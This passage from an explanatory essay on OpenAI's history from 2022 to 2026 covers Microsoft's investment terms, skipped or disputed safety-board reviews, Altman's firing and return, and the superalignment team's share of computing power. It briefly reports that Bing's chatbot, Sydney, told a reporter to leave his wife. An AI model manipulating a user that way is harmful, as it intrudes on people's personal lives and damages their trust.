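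Two outside directors have sworn that Altman did not tell the board about the launch, and his reported testimony does not contradict them, so Hagey's version is probably right. Whether Altman meant to hide anything is much less certain. He expected the launch to be minor, and not mentioning it is different from making a false statement. Toner's lack of surprise suggests that Altman habitually told the board too little, more than that he was keeping this launch secret.

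### Microsoft's $10 billion

According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath excerpts, Microsoft began negotiating a further $10 billion investment in OpenAI in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed as a product. Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed to generate $100 million in revenue to secure the money. OpenAI responded by enlarging the team that took products to market and trying to sell more to large businesses.

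Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft had pushed a charity into commerce, so their wording, such as "prodding", should be partly discounted. The dates and sums are harder to slant. If they are right, OpenAI had a revenue target and a larger sales team before the public had shown any interest in a chatbot. Altman was well into fundraising before he had a hit to show investors.

Microsoft announced the investment in January 2023 as a multibillion-dollar commitment. It did not give the sum, which news organisations reported as $10 billion. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in March 2021, though neither company had announced the second investment.

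The new terms greatly stretched the capped-profit arrangement. Microsoft could earn up to six times its $10 billion investment, or $60 billion, and this limit would rise by 20 percent a year, doubling in about four years if compounded. Microsoft's earlier investments had limits of $20 billion and $12 billion, so its total started at $92 billion. The company would receive 49 percent of OpenAI's profits. The nonprofit would get 2 percent until all the outside investors had received their returns, which totaled $261 billion according to the filing. Because the cap grows every year, the nonprofit would wait longer for the surplus, and might never receive it if profits grow slowly.

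The negotiations began months before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have caused them, but it probably made them easier to finish. It also changed what Microsoft wanted from OpenAI. According to the same filing, Nadella urged Altman to release a paid version of ChatGPT and kept checking on its progress.

### From a preview to a product

Of OpenAI's commercial steps, the subscription was the one most driven by unexpected demand. Each conversation used computing time on scarce chips, and OpenAI had planned for a tenth of the people who came in the first five days. Within a week, Altman said publicly that the company would have to charge at some point because of the cost. Users found the site full at busy times. KubeDojo's *The Product Shock* dates the introduction of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, to 1 February 2023. At first, subscribers were largely paying for faster answers and for access when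 the free service was overloaded.

Nadella's pressure and the revenue target would have encouraged OpenAI to charge for something eventually. But the 2022 plans described by Musk's lawyers were about businesses, and none involved millions of individuals paying by credit card. Judging by Lightcap's recollection, OpenAI's executives, like Hagey, had not foreseen a consumer company.

On 7 February, one day after Google announced a chatbot called Bard, Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft had secured the right to commercialise OpenAI's models in 2021 and had seen GPT-4 the previous summer, so it would probably have released a product of this kind however ChatGPT fared, but ChatGPT's success helps to explain the hurry. Bing's chatbot soon told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot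 ran on an early version of GPT-4, so members of the public had been talking to the model five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

On 1 March OpenAI let developers build the model behind ChatGPT into their own software through the API. It charged $0.002 for 1,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes, a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models. A dollar bought roughly 375,000 words. OpenAI said it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90 percent since December. It had always meant the API to be its business, but the price cut came from work on ChatGPT, which had become a business by accident. Engineers had spent all winter making the free chatbot affordable to run.

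Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the company had changed from a research-focused place where people talked about AGI safety into a more product-focused organisation, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Her description fits these months, though the sales team and the revenue target show that the change began earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Of the company's commercial steps that winter, this one owed the least to ChatGPT's unexpected success, because OpenAI had been preparing the model since the previous summer and had meant it to power the chatbot from the start. But that success did bring in customers for GPT-4. OpenAI offered the model to ChatGPT Plus subscribers immediately and put developers on a waiting list, while free users stayed on GPT-3.5.

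## GPT-4, the disputed safety reviews and the board, 2022 to 2023

In late 2022, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 for release, new models and features needed approval from a group called the deployment safety board. In Hagey's account, Altman overstated what the group had approved, did not tell the directors that one review had not happened, and gave a false reason for skipping another. These three episodes and his silence about ChatGPT's launch make up much of her explanation of why the directors stopped trusting him.

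### What the safety board was for

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the deployment safety board, which Hagey's excerpt calls the joint safety board. It decided whether a model was safe enough to release, a step AI Directory compares to "a final inspection before a product ships". It also reviewed new features, because a feature can change what people can do with a model. For example, customers who can train a model further may weaken its safeguards. Microsoft's participation made sense because it could put OpenAI's models into its own products, such as Bing.

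The nonprofit board was separate from the safety board, and its outside directors did not test models. They relied on Altman and his colleagues to tell them whether the safety board had done its reviews, so they could be misled about a review even if no unsafe product reached the public.

### Three features of GPT-4

In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner looked into it and found that only one had approval, according to Zvi's summary of Hagey's excerpt.

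McCauley's testimony supports Hagey's account that the dispute existed but adds little about what Altman said. Farrow and Marantz likewise list dissembling about safety requirements among the allegations in the documents that Sutskever and Amodei compiled. In a passage Zvi quotes, they add that neither set of documents contains "a smoking gun".

Altman may have mistaken features awaiting approval for approved ones. GPT-4 was not yet on public sale, so there was still time to review the two unapproved features. But a director who believed him would have had no reason to ask about them, and Toner discovered the error only because she checked.

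### The test in India

Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the safety board had approved it. Hagey reports that Altman did not tell the directors.

Farrow and Marantz write that McCauley, a board member, learned of "the breach" in India when an employee took her aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about it. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI.

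Rosie Campbell, the former policy researcher, confirmed the main facts at the 2026 trial, testifying that Microsoft had deployed the model through Bing before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", and that people would have to follow the process reliably before it was urgently needed.

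Altman's part is less certain. In his 2025 summary of Hagey's excerpt, Zvi wrote that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test. In 2026, discussing the New Yorker article, he wrote that someone at Microsoft had run it and that Altman had neglected to inform the board. Altman shares the blame for the missed review if he gave permission, but if he found out afterwards, his fault was keeping quiet. Campbell's reported testimony doesn't settle which version is correct, but both support Hagey's claim that Altman left the directors uninformed.

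Zvi also thinks the test may have done lasting damage. The chatbot was called Sydney, and later AI systems learned from text about its behaviour, so he suggests that releasing it plausibly affected all of them. Any such effect is hard to attribute to the Indian test, since Sydney became famous only after Microsoft opened its preview of the new Bing in February 2023.

Musk's lawyers used the episode to argue that Altman had neglected OpenAI's mission. They asked David Schizer, a Columbia law professor they were paying as an expert on nonprofits, about it. He replied that a chief executive who withholds such information from the board is "a big problem", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider. Schizer was judging the conduct as the lawyers described it and had no first-hand knowledge of it.

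### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Altman had told Murati that the legal department did not think the model needed to go through the safety board. Hagey reports that the head of the department denied saying this. The exchange was one of dozens of examples that Sutskever gathered for the other directors, largely from Slack screenshots that Murati had supplied.

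In a video deposition shown to jurors on 6 May 2026, a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth. She answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and AI Directory reports that his account did not match Altman's. Harrison Dupré (2026) also reported her answer in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview because she gave it under her own name and could face prosecution for lying. But it is not fully independent confirmation, since the memos and perhaps Hagey's excerpt already relied on her. Kwon could best confirm or correct the story. He still works at OpenAI, so the company was well placed to challenge Murati if she had misreported him. However, Kwon could tell Murati only what he himself had said, so Altman may still have misunderstood another lawyer.

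McCauley also testified about the false legal clearance. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, sarkariforms' copy of a Business Insider article, says in its account of her deposition that the clearance concerned GPT-4 Turbo's "launch in India". This seems to merge two episodes, since the directors had learned of the Indian test about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out.

Accounts differ on whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Murati said she made sure it did, according to AI Directory, but Musk's lawyer said it did not. Zvi also took Hagey's excerpt to mean the model had skipped review. He thought that decision was "not crazy" in itself, but he considered lying about the opinion of OpenAI's lawyer unacceptable.

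Murati is the better witness here because she was describing something she had done herself, whereas Musk's lawyer was arguing a case. She had some interest in saying that she had not let an unreviewed model through, but her answer also helped Altman by making his statement less consequential. The safety board probably did review the model. Murati's answer, as reported, doesn't include an end date for the review, so the board may or may not have finished before the release. Hagey's claim about what Altman told Murati doesn't depend on whether it did.

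### Why the directors fired Altman

Hagey calls a different lie the "most egregious". After Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of it. McCauley had not said this. She discussed the incident in her testimony, and Toner told the court that the directors worried about Altman "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get what he wanted.

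Altman lost Sutskever's trust at a bad time. The directors had been deadlocked for about a year over adding an AI safety expert to the board. Meanwhile, three of Altman's allies had left the board and had not been replaced, so it now had three executives and three outsiders (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). A new director could tip the balance, so the argument over a safety expert was also about control of the company. Zvi blames Altman for the deadlock, arguing that he could easily have filled the empty seats with friends.

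Sutskever's vote ended the tie. He had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's report on his testimony. Hagey traces Sutskever's search for a way to replace Altman to a dispute over who would direct research. Altman had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could direct it, and the company lost months of work to the confusion.

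Murati also complained that Brockman, who officially reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. Altman then brought the head of human resources to his private meetings with her until she agreed not to share her feedback with the board. The directors learned that Altman personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, which he had not told them. He said that this was temporary and for tax reasons.

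Fear of AI plays little part in these events. In her deposition, Murati described her criticism as "completely management related", according to techyes (2026), a copy of a report in The Verge. She had been asking Altman to "lead with clarity" and not to undermine her. She also testified that he said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She still wanted him to stay as chief executive.

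Toner likewise said that ChatGPT's safety was not the board's main worry. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has four children with Musk, recalled "extreme concern" on the board about the lack of any communication with the directors over the launch.

Hagey is probably right that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them, but safety had something to do with it too. McCauley said that the directors' job was to oversee the business, and that they lacked confidence that Altman's information let them make decisions "in an informed way". According to Farrow and Marantz, Sutskever thought that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Even a director who cared only about preventing catastrophe would need an honest chief executive. The board could conclude that it couldn't rely on Altman to tell it if a later model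 was dangerous, even if it didn't think GPT-4 Turbo was.

Zvi agrees with Hagey about the cause of the firing, which is why he disliked her opening with Thiel's warning about "the safety people". He doesn't doubt that the dinner conversation took place. He thinks that no safety faction carried out the firing, but that such warnings contributed to it indirectly by making Altman suspicious enough to mislead the board and try to remove Toner.

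Zvi goes further than Hagey, arguing that the directors either had a duty to fire Altman or were lying about what had happened. The directors could also have been honest but partly misinformed, since so much of their material came from Murati. She wanted to keep Altman, which shows that someone could believe the complaints and still think firing him was the wrong response.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". It made Murati interim chief executive without telling her why it had dismissed him. She and most of the staff turned against the directors, Microsoft backed Altman, and he returned within days with a largely new board.

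The staff's support for Altman showed less about his honesty than it seemed to. Campbell signed the letter calling for his return because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The crisis also came during a sale that would have let employees cash in some of their shares.

### OpenAI's defence

After Altman returned, the new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the firing. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

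OpenAI and Hagey therefore largely agree on the cause of the firing. Their agreement doesn't settle whether the loss of trust justified it. WilmerHale's finding is narrower than an endorsement of Altman, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust even if nothing compels it to.

Outsiders also cannot see how WilmerHale weighed the three review episodes, because its investigation produced no written report, as Tech Brew noted, citing the New Yorker article. Current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that the lack of disclosure shocked them. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Zvi concluded that the inquiry had looked mainly for criminal conduct and was "mostly fake". That verdict is harsher than the evidence requires, but OpenAI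 could have answered much of the criticism by publishing WilmerHale's reasoning.

Altman's reported testimony did not address the safety reviews either. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said, "I'm sure there is some time in my life when I have not," according to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). He called the firing "a mess I didn't make". His lawyer described the cross-examination as character assassination, and his legal team later complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

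The complaint has some force against the old grievances from other companies that Musk's lawyer read out. It is weaker against Murati, McCauley and Campbell, who testified about events at OpenAI during their own time there. Murati and Campbell had also wanted Altman to return, so they are hard to dismiss as his enemies.

### From 2024 to 2026

Hagey follows the dispute over safety beyond Altman's return, up to Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024. Leike and Sutskever had together led OpenAI's superalignment team, whose job was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned, Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

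Leike's complaint was partly about computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, potentially worth more than $1 billion. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that the team got between 1 and 2 percent. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati told him the promise had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

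OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in 2024 and disbanded Campbell's team, which had been preparing for AGI. Campbell testified that about half of her colleagues left the company instead of taking other jobs there. This is better evidence that commercial work was crowding out safety research than the three review episodes are, because it concerns where OpenAI put its people and chips over many months.

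In October 2025 OpenAI completed its move from the capped-profit structure to a more ordinary corporate one. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the company. All but one of its directors also sat on the board of the business, so nearly the same people oversaw the company for the charity and ran it for the shareholders. Hagey had called the earlier arrangement unstable, and bringing the two sides closer together removed much of the conflict she saw in it.

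In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped a release because of its own testing and said so openly, whereas in 2022 a director had to learn about the Indian test from an employee. OpenAI still set the standard and judged the result itself. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.
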